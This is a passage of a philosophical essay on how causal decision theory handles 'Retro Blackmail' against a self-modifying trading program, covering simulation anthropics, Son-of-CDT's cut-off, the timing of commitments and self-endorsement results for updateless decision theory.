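In Retro Blackmail, this keeps the forecast fixed. A model with the rewrite, the forecast and the loss passes the test as long as the rewrite can differ from the forecast, which it can because processors fail and blackmailers make mistakes. The model would fail only if someone stipulated that the blackmailer couldn't be wrong under any circumstances, which is a stronger assumption than that the blackmailer is always right.

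The drawback is that Gallow's version of CDT sometimes gives no advice. If you had to bet on the combined claim that the laws hold and the universe began in a certain way, no correct model would contain everything the bet depends on. Gallow isn't sure what advice would be right, because control over a combination doesn't always reduce to control over its parts. Suppose you could have flipped a coin but didn't. No choice open to you would have made it land heads, and none would have made it land tails. But you controlled whether it landed neither way, because flipping it would have made it land one way or the other.

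| Account | What differs if the payer had rewritten itself | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A law fails just before the rewrite | Still "pay" |
| Dorr | Microscopic details of the past | Still "pay" |
| Gallow | The rewrite and its effects | Still "pay" |
| Backtracking to the code | The original code and its effects | "Refuse" |

*Decision, causality, and predetermination* is less clear about whether the forecast stays fixed. It judges an option by what happens in worlds that match ours in every fact the decision doesn't causally affect, which seems to include the forecast. But it also evaluates the option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If the original code and the laws are among them, then assuming that rewriting is compatible with them means assuming that the code leads to rewriting, which a perfect forecaster would have foreseen. Taken at face value, this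 condition could bring back the "refuse" forecast, even though the proposal starts from the view that Newcomb cases support CDT.

Determinism gives a causal theorist good reason to worry about what she is supposing, but the theories built to preserve CDT mostly hold Monday's forecast fixed.

### An agent that might be the simulation

The blackmailer has the agent's code, so she can easily find out what the agent will do by running it. Suppose that on Monday she runs a copy in a simulation of Tuesday and watches whether it rewrites itself. The copy thinks just as the agent does, so if the copy can't tell that its Tuesday is simulated, the agent can't tell that its own is real.

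The causal graph now needs another node, the simulated rewrite, between the original code and the forecast. Intervening on the real rewrite still leaves the forecast unchanged, but intervening on the simulated rewrite changes it, because an arrow runs from the simulated rewrite to the forecast. An agent that doesn't know whether it is choosing the real or the simulated rewrite has to average over both cases, which it can do without backtracking.

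Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit this line of thought to Neal, Scott Aaronson and Jessica Taylor, among others. In Newcomb's problem, if you think there is an even chance that you are the predictor's simulation, taking one box has a 50% chance of gaining your real counterpart $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing you $1,000. CDT then favours one box by $499,500 in expectation, and it favours one box whenever the probability that you are the simulation is above one in 1,001.

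Blackmail asks for more suspicion. Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose it expects the other instance to stay a payer. If it is the simulation, rewriting itself makes the blackmailer forecast a refusal, she withholds the threat, and the real agent saves $100 million. If it is the real agent, the simulation has already led her to forecast payment, the threat is coming, and rewriting adds $50 million to the loss. Rewriting wins when

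100*s* > 50(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* > 1/3.

At *s* = 1/2 the figures are as follows.

| Loss to the real agent ($ millions) | If this is the simulation | If this is the real agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay a payer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0 | 150 | 75 |

A CDT agent with an even chance of being the simulated copy therefore rewrites itself to refuse, and so does the copy. The blackmailer sees the copy do this and makes no threat.

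The threshold falls if the agent thinks the other instance might rewrite itself. Let *r* be the probability that it does. A simulation whose real counterpart will refuse has even more to gain by rewriting, since a threat would cost that counterpart $150 million. A real agent whose simulation has already rewritten itself has nothing to lose by rewriting, because it will not be threatened. Working through the four combinations gives a threshold of *s* > (1 − *r*)/3. An agent that is sure its counterpart will rewrite itself therefore has reason to do the same at any *s* above zero.

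This repairs a weakness in the better of the two outcomes that CDT allowed before, where the slightest doubt or expense tipped the agent back to paying. With even a 10 per cent chance of being the simulation, an agent that fully expects its counterpart to rewrite itself favours the rewrite by $15 million, so small doubts no longer change its choice. But the bad outcome also survives at 10 per cent, because an agent that expects its counterpart to stay a payer is still below the threshold of one-third.

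A larger demand also makes refusal easier to justify. If the agent expects its counterpart to pay, the threshold is 1 − *d*/*h*, where *d* is the demand and *h* is the damage. If the blackmailer asked for $70 million instead of $100 million, the threshold would rise to about 0.53, and an agent with *s* = 1/2 that expected its counterpart to pay would stay a payer. It could still rewrite itself if it expected its counterpart to do so. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues prove that under certain conditions CDT permits the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand, but CDT may permit others too.

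If the simulation continues to Wednesday and includes a demand, the agent may not need to rewrite itself. When it sees the demand, it can consider whether it is the simulation, and by the same arithmetic it should refuse if *s* is above one-third. If the agent is sure its counterpart refuses, it can conclude from the demand that it is the simulation, because the blackmailer threatens no real agent whose simulation refuses.

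How large *s* should be is a separate problem. With one simulation and one real agent, an even split is natural. A blackmailer who ran three copies, and called off the threat if any of them became a refuser, would raise *s* to 3/4. Setting *s* is harder when she doesn't always simulate. Cooper and colleagues discuss a predictor who tosses a coin, simulates the chooser on tails and guesses at random on heads, which makes her 75 per cent accurate. "Halfers" and "thirders" disagree about how likely you are to be the simulation if you find yourself choosing. Halfers keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the two instances, which gives 1/4. Thirders treat the three possible positions (real after heads, real after tails, simulated after tails) as equally likely, which gives 1/3.

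If our blackmailer takes the predictor's place, what the agent does depends on whether it is a halfer or a thirder. If it expects its counterpart to pay, both views give a probability of 1/2 that the agent is real and a threat is coming, so rewriting itself has an expected cost of $25 million. A halfer expects rewriting to save a quarter of $100 million, which is also $25 million, so it is indifferent. A thirder expects rewriting to save $33.3 million, so it rewrites itself.

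All of this requires that the agent could itself be the process that produces the forecast. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of people is possible only by simulating their thoughts, so a chooser facing such a good predictor has grounds to suspect that it is the simulation. Neal regards such simulation of human beings as beyond present technology, but simulating a program is routine. However, accurate prediction is weaker evidence of simulation when the chooser is a program, especially one that follows CDT, because the blackmailer can work out what CDT recommends with pencil and paper. Her calculation contains no process that deliberates about whether to rewrite itself, so if the agent knows that she works this way, *s* is zero and it stays a payer.

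Cooper and colleagues suggest that even then the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction. They argue that what counts as "me" depends only on how a thing behaves, and the prediction will behave exactly as the agent does. They also develop a way to assign the probabilities without simulations. I find the argument for identifying with a prediction much less compelling than the case of a running copy, because an agent that can't distinguish its situation from a copy's is ignorant of something, while an agent that thinks it might be a prediction has adopted a view about what it is.

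Their methods don't cover every version of this blackmailer, because they require the predictor's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's probability of choosing each option. A blackmailer who runs a copy once and acts on the result meets that condition, but one who calculates the agent's exact probability of paying, and releases the virus only if it is above 60 per cent, does not, because her behaviour jumps at the cut-off. Cooper and colleagues show that, for some problems with jumps of this kind, no reasonable way of assigning the probabilities always makes CDT agree with the policy that was best beforehand.

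The simulated agent must also care what happens to the real one. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that defends one-boxing on these grounds, acknowledges that this assumption may be its weak point. The blackmailer can switch the simulation off once she has her answer, so the simulated agent will never own or lose a dollar. Let *w* be the weight that the agent, if it is the simulation, gives to the real agent's losses. Rewriting is then the better choice when 100*sw* > 50(1 − *s*), or *s* > 1/(1 + 2*w*). Full concern (*w* = 1) gives a threshold of one-third, and half as much concern (*w* = 1/2) raises it to one-half. An agent that cares only about its own money still pays at any *s* below 1, so a blackmailer who finds that preference in the code can simulate the agent as often as she likes without changing its choice.

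## What would a causal agent turn itself into?

A CDT agent that leaves itself open to Monday's blackmailer still has a reason to rewrite itself on Tuesday, because code that refuses to pay would deter blackmail by anyone who steals it later. So the agent will probably adopt new code. Monday's blackmailer cares how that code will treat a demand from someone who worked from the old code.

### Why the agent wants to fix its own standard

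According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can adopt any decision procedure at time *t* will turn itself into an agent that forever after does what a causal counterfactual constructed at *t* would have recommended.

Let π be a policy that specifies what the new agent will do in each situation it might meet. Let E*ₜ*(U(π)) be the expected utility, calculated at *t*, of installing an agent that follows π. The CDT agent installs the π that maximizes this value. When a demand arrives later, the new agent does what π prescribes, even if paying would by then have better effects.

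The explanation depends on the agent's optimization target, which is Soares and Fallenstein's term for an agent's preferences together with its method of constructing counterfactuals. In the copying case, the agent's preferences stayed the same, but its target changed from favouring cooperation to favouring defection. A CDT agent that foresees such a change will give something up to prevent it.

The same thing happens with blackmail. Suppose a second blackmailer steals the agent's code on Wednesday and sends a threat on Friday. On Tuesday the agent can still influence her forecast by installing code that refuses to pay. By Friday the forecast is in the past, and an ordinary CDT agent would pay her. To prevent this, the agent on Tuesday makes its successor keep treating only forecasts made after Tuesday as open to influence. The successor therefore refuses the second blackmailer but still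 pays the first, because Monday's forecast was already in the past on Tuesday.

In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), Vladimir Nesov compares this to a loss of values. A CDT agent acts as if it cares only about its causal future, which shrinks as time passes. Rewriting itself stops the shrinking but doesn't recover what the agent has already lost, because an agent that no longer gives weight to Monday's forecast has no reason to build a successor that does.

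### Son-of-CDT

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes how the resulting agent, Son-of-CDT, would behave in Newcomb's problem with a predictor called Omega. If Omega examined the new agent, Son-of-CDT takes one box. If Omega examined the CDT parent and worked out what the child would be like, Son-of-CDT takes both. Its response to blackmail likewise depends on whether the blackmailer examined it or its parent.

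| What the predictor examined | Newcomb's problem | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Son-of-CDT's own code | Takes one box | Refuses |
| The CDT parent's code, from which she forecast the child | Takes both boxes | Pays |

Monday's blackmailer belongs in the bottom row. Son-of-CDT will still pay her even if she predicts every line of its code correctly, because she learned about it from the CDT agent that wrote it.

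According to Arbital, the moment when the CDT agent wrote the new code has a "magical significance" for Son-of-CDT. Any further agents it builds will keep that moment as their cut-off. Suppose Son-of-CDT is created on Tuesday, a blackmailer reads its code on Wednesday and forecasts its next version, and it rewrites itself on Friday. If each successor set a new cut-off when it was created, the Friday version would pay the blackmailer, because her forecast came before Friday's rewrite. The original agent could foresee this on Tuesday and had good reason to prevent it, so the cut-off stays at Tuesday and the Friday version refuses to pay.

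A 2026 revision of the entry on the Alignment Forum wiki makes this clearer. Son-of-CDT now acts as if it controls things that are logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its "moment of original creation", a phrase that replaces "its creation". The revision also dates the cut-off from when the CDT agent first wrote Son-of-CDT code, rather than just code, so a trading program that wrote ordinary software before Tuesday would not have set its cut-off by doing so. Both versions define the cut-off by what the creation caused, though people discussing it online often simplify this to a clock time.

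Careful planning doesn't remove the cut-off. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines Alice and Bob, two firm believers in CDT, who decide to commit in advance to the best policy for every problem like Newcomb's. After much mathematics, they arrive at something very like the theories of CDT's critics, without ever doubting CDT. The commenter dxu replies that Alice and Bob would still take both boxes if Omega made its prediction before they talked, even if Omega had foreseen how the talk would end. A participant in the forum discussion *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that no amount of self-modification lets a CDT agent escape this, because the agent would have to want something that CDT gives it no reason to want.

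### The dispute over seven o'clock

Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, in the blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The post claims, without proof, that a CDT agent able to modify itself becomes "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". In the comments, Yudkowsky and a reader argued about whether the agent would cripple its successor in this way.

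In their example, a CDT agent rewrites itself at 7:00 p.m., and Omega examines its code at 6:59. The reader pointed out that Omega is an excellent predictor, so at 6:59 it already knows that the agent will rewrite itself a minute later and take one box from then on. Yudkowsky answered that this makes no difference to a CDT agent, because changing its code at 7:00 causes Omega to fill the box only if Omega looks after 7:00.

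The reader then argued that the agent's choice at seven is between two new algorithms, not between one box and two. It can adopt plain TDT, or TDT with an exception clause that says to go back to the old algorithm if Omega made its prediction before seven. The reader could see no motive for adding the clause, "even by straight CDT".

Yudkowsky replied that the clause is worth $1,000. When the agent compares the two algorithms, it holds the contents of the box fixed for any Omega that looked before seven. With the clause, the new agent will also take the transparent box and collect the extra $1,000. The agent doesn't take into account that Omega foresaw which algorithm it would choose. If it did, Yudkowsky said, it would already be following TDT and would have taken one box.

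CDT in its usual form doesn't include self-modification, and the reader eventually traced the disagreement to an ambiguity in how to add it. The reader had assumed that the old algorithm chooses a new one without trying to control its individual decisions, while Yudkowsky had assumed that the old algorithm makes each of those decisions. The reader thought the first assumption was more sensible, partly because it gives better results, but conceded that the second might be truer to the spirit of CDT. They ended the discussion without resolving the question, which the reader said needed a more precise language than English.

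Yudkowsky seems right about the motive. If the clause is an option, CDT has to compare the effects of including it with the effects of leaving it out, and including it gains $1,000 for every earlier prediction the agent expects to meet. The reader's point about micromanagement matters for a different reason. An agent might have only a short list of ready-made algorithms to choose from, or might find exceptions hard to write and maintain, and then $1,000 may not be enough for it to include the clause.

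### When the clause is worth its cost

Three quantities determine whether a CDT agent facing blackmail writes the clause. Let *B* be the expected gain from deterring blackmailers who will read the new code. Let *L* be the agent's estimate of the expected loss from refusing blackmailers who based their forecasts on the old code. Let *k* be the cost of having the clause. The table shows each option's value relative to keeping the old code, first in general and then with *B* = 40, *L* = 5 and *k* = 8, in millions of dollars.

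| Option | Value by CDT's reckoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old code | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse every threat | *B* − *L* | 35 |
| Refuse, with the exception clause | *B* − *k* | 32 |

The agent rewrites itself to refuse every threat if *L* is the smallest of *L*, *k* and *B*, and adopts the clause if *k* is the smallest. If *B* is the smallest, it doesn't rewrite itself. In plain Retro Blackmail, *B* is zero because there are no later blackmailers to deter. The agent then keeps its old code even if the clause isn't available, so the reader's assumption about micromanagement wouldn't have saved the agent.

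If an agent sees a one-in-ten chance of a threat from somebody with the old code, and refusing such a threat costs $50 million more than paying, then *L* is 5. The clause would save that expected $5 million but costs $8 million, so the agent leaves it out. It refuses every threat and accepts the expected loss in exchange for simpler code.

In fact the agent won't lose the $5 million. If there is a blackmailer who has the old code and forecasts well, she will predict on Monday that the agent will leave out the clause, so she won't threaten it. The agent also saves the $10 million it would have expected to pay her with its old code. Refusing every threat is therefore worth $50 million more than keeping the old code, whereas the agent had estimated the difference at $35 million. CDT doesn't count the other $15 million as a benefit of the rewrite, because the rewrite doesn't cause the forecast,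 but the agent still gets that money as a by-product of economising on code.

The agent may notice part of this. Once it sees that it will refuse every threat, it should expect a good forecaster to have foreseen this, so its estimate of *L* falls towards zero, which further strengthens the case against paying for the clause.

The result is worse when the agent is certain that a blackmailer has its old code. Then *L* is 50(1 − *q*), where *q* is again the agent's probability that she has forecast a refusal. With *k* at 8, the agent leaves out the clause only if *q* is above 0.84. An agent that expects a "pay" forecast writes the clause, one that expects a "refuse" forecast leaves it out, and both turn out to be right about the forecast. The "refuse" outcome is the better one. Earlier, when rewriting had no benefit except against Monday's blackmailer, a dollar's worth of electricity was enough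 to prevent it. Here the expense comes from writing the clause, so the better outcome is still possible when the agent has up to 16 per cent doubt that she has forecast a refusal.

So a lot depends on how large *k* is. One more line of code takes almost no computation, but applying it could be expensive. The agent would have to find out where each blackmailer got her information, and anyone who had read the new code would have a reason to pretend she had seen only the old code. Each successful lie would cost the agent $100 million and encourage others to try. A CDT agent that expected many such lies might decide that refusing everybody was cheaper, while one that could reliably check each blackmailer's story would write the clause.

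### Why not build a logical decision theorist?

Some people doubt that CDT would produce anything with a cut-off. One forum participant imagined a CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It can keep control, hand over to a successor with a cut-off at seven in the morning, or hand over to a successor with no cut-off that follows logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes TDT and FDT. In Newcomb problems where the prediction came before seven, the successor without a cut-off would win more money and so make more paperclips. The participant argued that the CDT agent will build this successor because it can get those extra paperclips only by doing so.

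A successor without a cut-off does better against an early predictor only if she has already filled the box, and, contrary to the objection, building the successor at seven doesn't bring that about. When others pointed this out, the objector acknowledged assuming, without saying so, that launching a successor would make Omega predict again and refill the box. In that version the prediction comes after the rewrite and depends on it, so Son-of-CDT takes one box too.

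The objector had also suggested that an agent might create a successor that behaves in a way the agent would never commit itself to. CDT rules this out, because making a commitment and building a successor are both physical acts, and CDT judges both by their effects. Another participant proposed treating a self-modifying agent as a series of agents, each choosing the next, so that any reason against making the commitment is equally a reason against building the successor.

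The objection is correct that "LDT for later predictions, CDT for earlier ones" describes Son-of-CDT only if other people respond to what the agent does. If a wealthy eccentric rewarded programs that always choose the first option in alphabetical order, a CDT agent might turn itself into such a program. Son-of-CDT is whatever program would have the best effects if installed, and in a strange enough world it might have no short description.

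Causal theorists can draw on this to defend CDT. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, grants that a superintelligence could reward you for believing that Paris is in Ohio, though the belief would still be false. Similarly, wanting to become a different sort of agent may only show that someone is rewarding the change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They object that, under CDT, agents should stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for those already under way. They report that the philosophers Burgess and Joyce accept this result and hold that being inconsistent over time can be rational.

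### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

If self-endorsement is a fair test, some theory ought to pass it. TDT was meant to, but Wei Dai described a problem case in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Omega has two programs that follow TDT, you submit a third, and two of the three play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If you submit a CDT program, each TDT program faces it half the time and the other TDT program half the time. A TDT program then gets 2.5 on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Your CDT program defects and gets 6, where a TDT program would have got 5, so a TDT agent would apparently prefer to submit a CDT program.

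Yudkowsky replied that TDT was for problems in which your payoff depends on what you decide, whereas Dai's other players were responding to how your program reached its decision. A similar restriction appears in the recent mathematics. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties "tile" if an agent with them never has a motive to change them. They regard tiling as a strict condition of rationality that CDT fails because of Newcomb's problem.

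Their positive results concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned its situation. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent compares complete policies and follows the one with the highest expected utility, conditional on its following that policy. Some policies include self-modification. Each of these has an "effective policy" with the same outward behaviour, in which the agent only pretends to change its code and then acts as the changed code would have.

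The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A policy that involves rewriting therefore has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which involves no rewriting. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Retro Blackmail seems to meet the fairness condition, because the blackmailer only wants to know whether she will be paid. She makes no distinction between an agent that installs refusing code on Tuesday and one that keeps its code but refuses on Thursday. A UDT 1.1 agent expects that if its policy is to refuse, the forecast will be "refuse" and it will lose nothing, so it refuses without needing Tuesday's opportunity to rewrite itself. A causal theorist will object that this reasoning lets Monday's forecast vary with the agent's response, even if the theorem follows.

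Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result. UDT 1.1 makes all its choices in one enormous calculation, so an earlier self never has to trust a later one whose choices it can't foresee. UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time, is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions and forgets the first before the second. Pressing green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If a UDT 1.0 agent expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now.

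They prove that UDT 1.0 has no incentive to rewrite itself either, if it doesn't fall into traps like this one, but they call that assumption bold and unjustifiable. A more careful theorem allows each self-modification to change only one choice. It also requires the agent to know how good its next choice will be before knowing what it will choose, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you find it. These proofs treat self-modification as a special kind of act that always works. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust project update*, a follow-up paper called *Communication & Trust* drops that idea and assumes that every act has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

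An agent that has no wish to rewrite itself can still be blackmailed, however. A CDT agent has no such wish in plain Retro Blackmail, and it still loses $100 million. Son-of-CDT should be stable in many more situations than CDT, because it judges every later rewrite by the standard fixed on Tuesday, and its existing policy is already the best one available by that standard. If that policy includes the exception clause, Son-of-CDT will have no reason to delete it, and anyone with a copy of the original code can keep collecting money from it.

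## Is it the date of the commitment that matters, or its causal link to the rewrite?

Son-of-CDT, the program a CDT agent would turn itself into, usually resists threats that come after the rewrite and gives in to threats that came before, because effects come after their causes. People often treat this as a rule, but it gives the wrong answer for some blackmailers, such as one who steals an old copy of the code after the rewrite and only then makes her forecast.

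### Where the clock comes from

Arbital sums up Son-of-CDT as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". In its example, an agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, and Omega makes a prediction at 9am. The agent wants its new self to take one box if Omega is using a brain scan made at 8am, but both boxes if the scan was made at 6am. The prediction comes two hours after the rewrite in both cases, so the time that matters here is the time of the scan.

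The same goes for copies. In Arbital's Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent that rewrites itself at seven cooperates with a clone made at eight but defects against one made at six, even though the earlier clone also rewrites itself at seven and ends up with an identical decision theory.

Forum discussions have been less precise about what the date applies to. One introductory post said that a rewritten CDT agent will care only about decisions other agents make after the rewrite. In another discussion, someone explained that such an agent takes part only in deals that start in its future. Neither mentions when the other party got her information.

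In a comment, Vladimir Nesov questioned the introductory post's wording and guessed that time matters less than whether the other agents' decisions depend causally on the physical event of deciding to rewrite. If so, the new agent won't care about its influence on a later decision that somebody makes for other reasons. Nesov also considered a case where others took a snapshot of the agent just before the rewrite and can predict everything it will do. The new agent would treat them differently depending on whether they respond to what they see it do or to identical conclusions they drew from the snapshot.

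The post's author agreed, and explained that the simpler wording was meant to help novices. Nesov was less confident, and asked whether anyone understood the effect well enough to call the guess obviously correct, since it came from intuition about what a CDT agent cares about. The author conceded that nobody really understood the effect yet, though the guess looked valid informally.

Soares and Fallenstein's account of the rewrite supports Nesov's guess. On that account, the agent installs whatever policy scores best under a causal counterfactual constructed at the moment of the rewrite. Take any one blackmailer. Let *x* be the probability that she threatens the agent if it installs code that refuses her, and *y* the probability that she does so if it installs code that pays her. With the usual demand and damage, refusing costs 150*x* and paying costs 100*y*, in millions of dollars. The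 agent therefore installs a refusal when

150*x* < 100*y*, that is, when *x* < ⅔*y*.

If the rewrite has no effect on the blackmailer's threat, the probability of a threat is the same whether the agent will refuse (*x*) or pay (*y*), and the agent pays. If she reads the new code and threatens only payers, *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the agent refuses. The comparison doesn't include the date of the commitment, but it does assume that the agent can tell blackmailers apart and write a separate instruction for each without loss.

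The comparison also shows that a causal link to the rewrite isn't enough. A blackmailer might read the new code and then release the virus whatever she finds in it. Then *x* and *y* are both 1, and the agent pays her. Refusing is worthwhile only if it makes the threat less likely by more than a third.

### Four blackmailers

A blackmailer can commit to a threat before she has the information it depends on, or long after the events that information describes. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday. To commit on Monday, the blackmailer builds a device that she can't switch off. She can set it to read the agent's code on Wednesday and release the virus only if that code would pay. Or she can build Monday's forecast into it, so that it releases the virus on Wednesday if she forecast payment. If she waits until Wednesday to commit, she can likewise read the new code or rely on the old.

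| She commits on | Her threat depends on | Policy by date | CDT's policy | CDT's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | What her device reads in the new code on Wednesday | Pay | Refuse | The rewrite changes what the device reads |
| Monday | A forecast from the old code | Pay | Pay | The rewrite leaves the forecast as it was |
| Wednesday | What she reads in the new code | Refuse | Refuse | The rewrite changes what she reads |
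| Wednesday | A forecast from the old code | Refuse | Pay | The forecast comes later but doesn't depend on the rewrite |

Going by the date leads to the wrong policy for the Monday device that reads new code. An agent that did so would install code that pays, the device would find that code, and the agent would lose $100 million. If the agent instead installed code that refuses, the device would do nothing. The blackmailer has irrevocably committed herself only to running a test, and the agent's choice of code still determines the result.

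Going by the date would also mislead the agent about the blackmailer who forecasts on Wednesday from the old code. Suppose she copied the original program on Monday and didn't read it until Wednesday, after the agent had installed its new code on Tuesday. Even if the agent had installed different code, she would have read the same copy and made the same forecast, so CDT installs code that pays her.

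An agent that went by the date would refuse her. By CDT's standards, that is a mistake that costs an extra $50 million. But a good forecaster would learn from the old code that the agent would adopt the date rule, and so would not threaten it. Misapplying CDT in this way would therefore save the agent the $100 million it would lose to her if it applied CDT correctly.

Nesov's snapshot case is even stranger, because the two kinds of Wednesday blackmailer can know exactly the same things. One reads the new code off the machine. The other has only the old copy, but if she predicts well enough, she can write out the same code line for line. Son-of-CDT still pays the one with the old copy and refuses the one who read the new code.

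A causal theorist needn't find this odd. If you light a fire, the thermometer reading rises, but yesterday's forecast of the room's temperature stays the same, even if the forecaster knew you would light it. Nobody lights a fire in order to have had a high forecast. The critics will reply that nobody is paid according to such forecasts, and that if somebody were, the example would become Newcomb's problem. The comparison makes the causal position easier to understand, but it won't persuade anyone who takes one box.

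### A blackmailer out of range

Nesov's other example was agents too far from the rewrite for any signal to reach them in time. Suppose the blackmailer has taken a copy of the original code to a station ten light-years away. On Wednesday she transmits the virus if she forecasts that the agent will pay. News of Tuesday's rewrite won't reach her for ten years, so the rewrite can't affect her decision. Son-of-CDT pays when the demand arrives ten years later.

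Under a policy based on dates, the agent should refuse her, because she decided on Wednesday and the rewrite happened on Tuesday. But according to special relativity, two events have no fixed order if no signal could travel from either to the other. An observer moving from the agent towards the blackmailer at more than about 82 kilometres per second would date her decision before the rewrite. The policy would therefore have to specify which observer's dates to use. A policy based on causal links avoids this choice, because all observers agree that no signal could have travelled between the two events.

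One forum participant raised a similar problem, asking what Son-of-CDT would do in a universe with closed timelike curves, paths through space and time that lead back to their own past. The reply was that we don't seem to live in such a universe. If we did, and news of Tuesday's rewrite could reach Monday's blackmailer, CDT would have a reason to refuse her despite the earlier date.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

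Asking whether a threat "came before" the rewrite may mean asking when the version of the code that the blackmailer uses was written, when she acquired it, or when she committed herself. In Arbital's brain-scan example, acquiring the information and fixing its contents happen together, because a scan captures the brain as it is at that moment. With software the two can be years apart, since programmers keep old versions.

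Here are four blackmailers who differ in these dates. The programmers finished the original code on Sunday, and the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday.

| What she does | Version written | Version acquired | Threatener committed | CDT's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the running program after the rewrite | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Refuse |
| Raids the archive after the rewrite | Sunday | Wednesday | Thursday | Pay |
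| Copies the running program before the rewrite | Sunday | Monday | Thursday | Pay |
| Builds a device that will read the running program | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday | Refuse |

The archive thief gets her copy and commits herself on the same days as the woman who copies the running program on Wednesday. The agent pays the thief only because the thief's copy is older.

This is why rewriting before the theft doesn't help against a thief who will get the original version. Soares explained this to a forum participant who thought committing before the theft would be enough.

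Even the date when someone wrote the stolen version is only a guide to whether the rewrite affected it. Suppose that on Wednesday a technician rebuilds the original program from archived files, and the thief takes the rebuilt copy. The copy is newer than the rewrite, but the rewrite had no effect on its contents, so CDT pays the thief.

An agent may decide to rewrite itself before the new code takes over, and Nesov's comment refers to the decision. Suppose that on Sunday night the agent starts a timer that will replace its code on Tuesday, and that nobody, including the agent, can stop it. On Monday the blackmailer copies the whole system, including the timer and the new code. She sees that the agent will be a refuser by Wednesday and doesn't threaten it. The program she copied was still a payer on Monday, but Sunday's decision had already changed what she would find. A CDT agent that foresaw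 this would start the timer.

A mere plan to rewrite itself on Tuesday would not protect the agent, because it would think again on Tuesday and drop the plan.

### When she may or may not look

The agent may not know whether its choice will affect the other party. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) describes a version of Newcomb's problem with this uncertainty. The predictor either has already decided whether to fill the box, based on a prediction, or will wait to see what you choose. If he waits, taking one box makes you $999,000 better off. If he has already decided, it makes you $1,000 worse off. CDT therefore favours taking one box if the chance that he is waiting is more than one in a thousand.

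The same uncertainty can arise with blackmail. Suppose that the blackmailer inspects the new code with probability *v*, and otherwise relies on a forecast that the agent will pay. An agent that stays a payer loses $100 million whether she looks or not. An agent that becomes a refuser loses nothing if she looks and $150 million if she doesn't. Rewriting is the better choice when

150(1 − *v*) < 100, that is, when *v* > 1/3.

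| Probability that she inspects the new code | Cost of staying a payer ($ millions) | Cost of rewriting to refuse ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 120 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that suspected it might be the blackmailer's simulation also needed the probability of this to be above one-third. The thresholds agree because both apply to the probability that the agent's choice can physically affect whether the blackmailer makes a threat.

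She might learn of the rewrite from an inspection, from an employee, or by noticing that the agent has begun to trade differently. All of these count towards *v* if the news reaches her before she releases the virus and she acts on it.

If the agent isn't sure that she has forecast payment, a smaller chance of an inspection is enough. Let *q* again be the agent's probability that she has forecast refusal. The chance of an inspection, *v*, must then exceed (1 − *q*)/(3 − *q*). This threshold is slightly under 5 per cent at *q* = 0.9, and at *q* = 1 any chance of an inspection is enough.

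When *v* is above one-third, the agent rewrites itself whatever it believes about the forecast. A blackmailer who forecasts well and knows *v* can work this out from the original code. She will forecast a refusal, so she won't threaten the agent even if she never looks. The $75 million loss the agent expects at *v* = 0.5 therefore doesn't happen.

When *v* is below one-third, the agent's expectations can still decide the outcome, as they did when she never looked. At *v* = 0.2, an agent that is sure of a "pay" forecast expects to lose $120 million by rewriting itself and $100 million by staying a payer, so it stays a payer. An agent that is sure of a "refuse" forecast expects to lose nothing by rewriting itself and $20 million by staying a payer, because she might look, so it rewrites itself.

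These figures assume that the agent must treat her the same way whether she looked or not. If the agent can find out afterwards whether she looked, it can install code that refuses her if she did and pays her if she didn't. When the agent expects a "pay" forecast, this code costs 100(1 − *v*), less than either alternative whenever *v* is between 0 and 1. At *v* = 0.5 it costs $50 million, so CDT chooses it.

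But the blackmailer can foresee this code too. When she doesn't look, she expects the agent to pay, and it does. The agent loses $50 million on average. If it had been unable to tell whether she looked, it would have refused outright and lost nothing. Being better at finding out where a blackmailer got her information can therefore make a CDT agent poorer.

### Committing as of an earlier date

One way to repair CDT is to move the cut-off earlier. The forum participant whom Soares corrected had proposed that an agent should do whatever a CDT agent would have wanted to commit to, given a free, magical chance before the universe began. This agent refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail. If the rule is already in the agent's original code, the blackmailer sees it and leaves the agent alone.

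The participant accepted that a pure CDT agent would never turn itself into an agent of this kind, but pointed out that people aren't pure CDT agents and can adopt the rule if they like it.

The imaginary commitment has to be dated before the programmers wrote the version the thief holds. If the agent asks what it would have committed to on Monday morning, just before the theft, a thief with Sunday's version still gets her money. If the agent instead imagines committing before the universe began, it doesn't need to find out when the programmers wrote that version.

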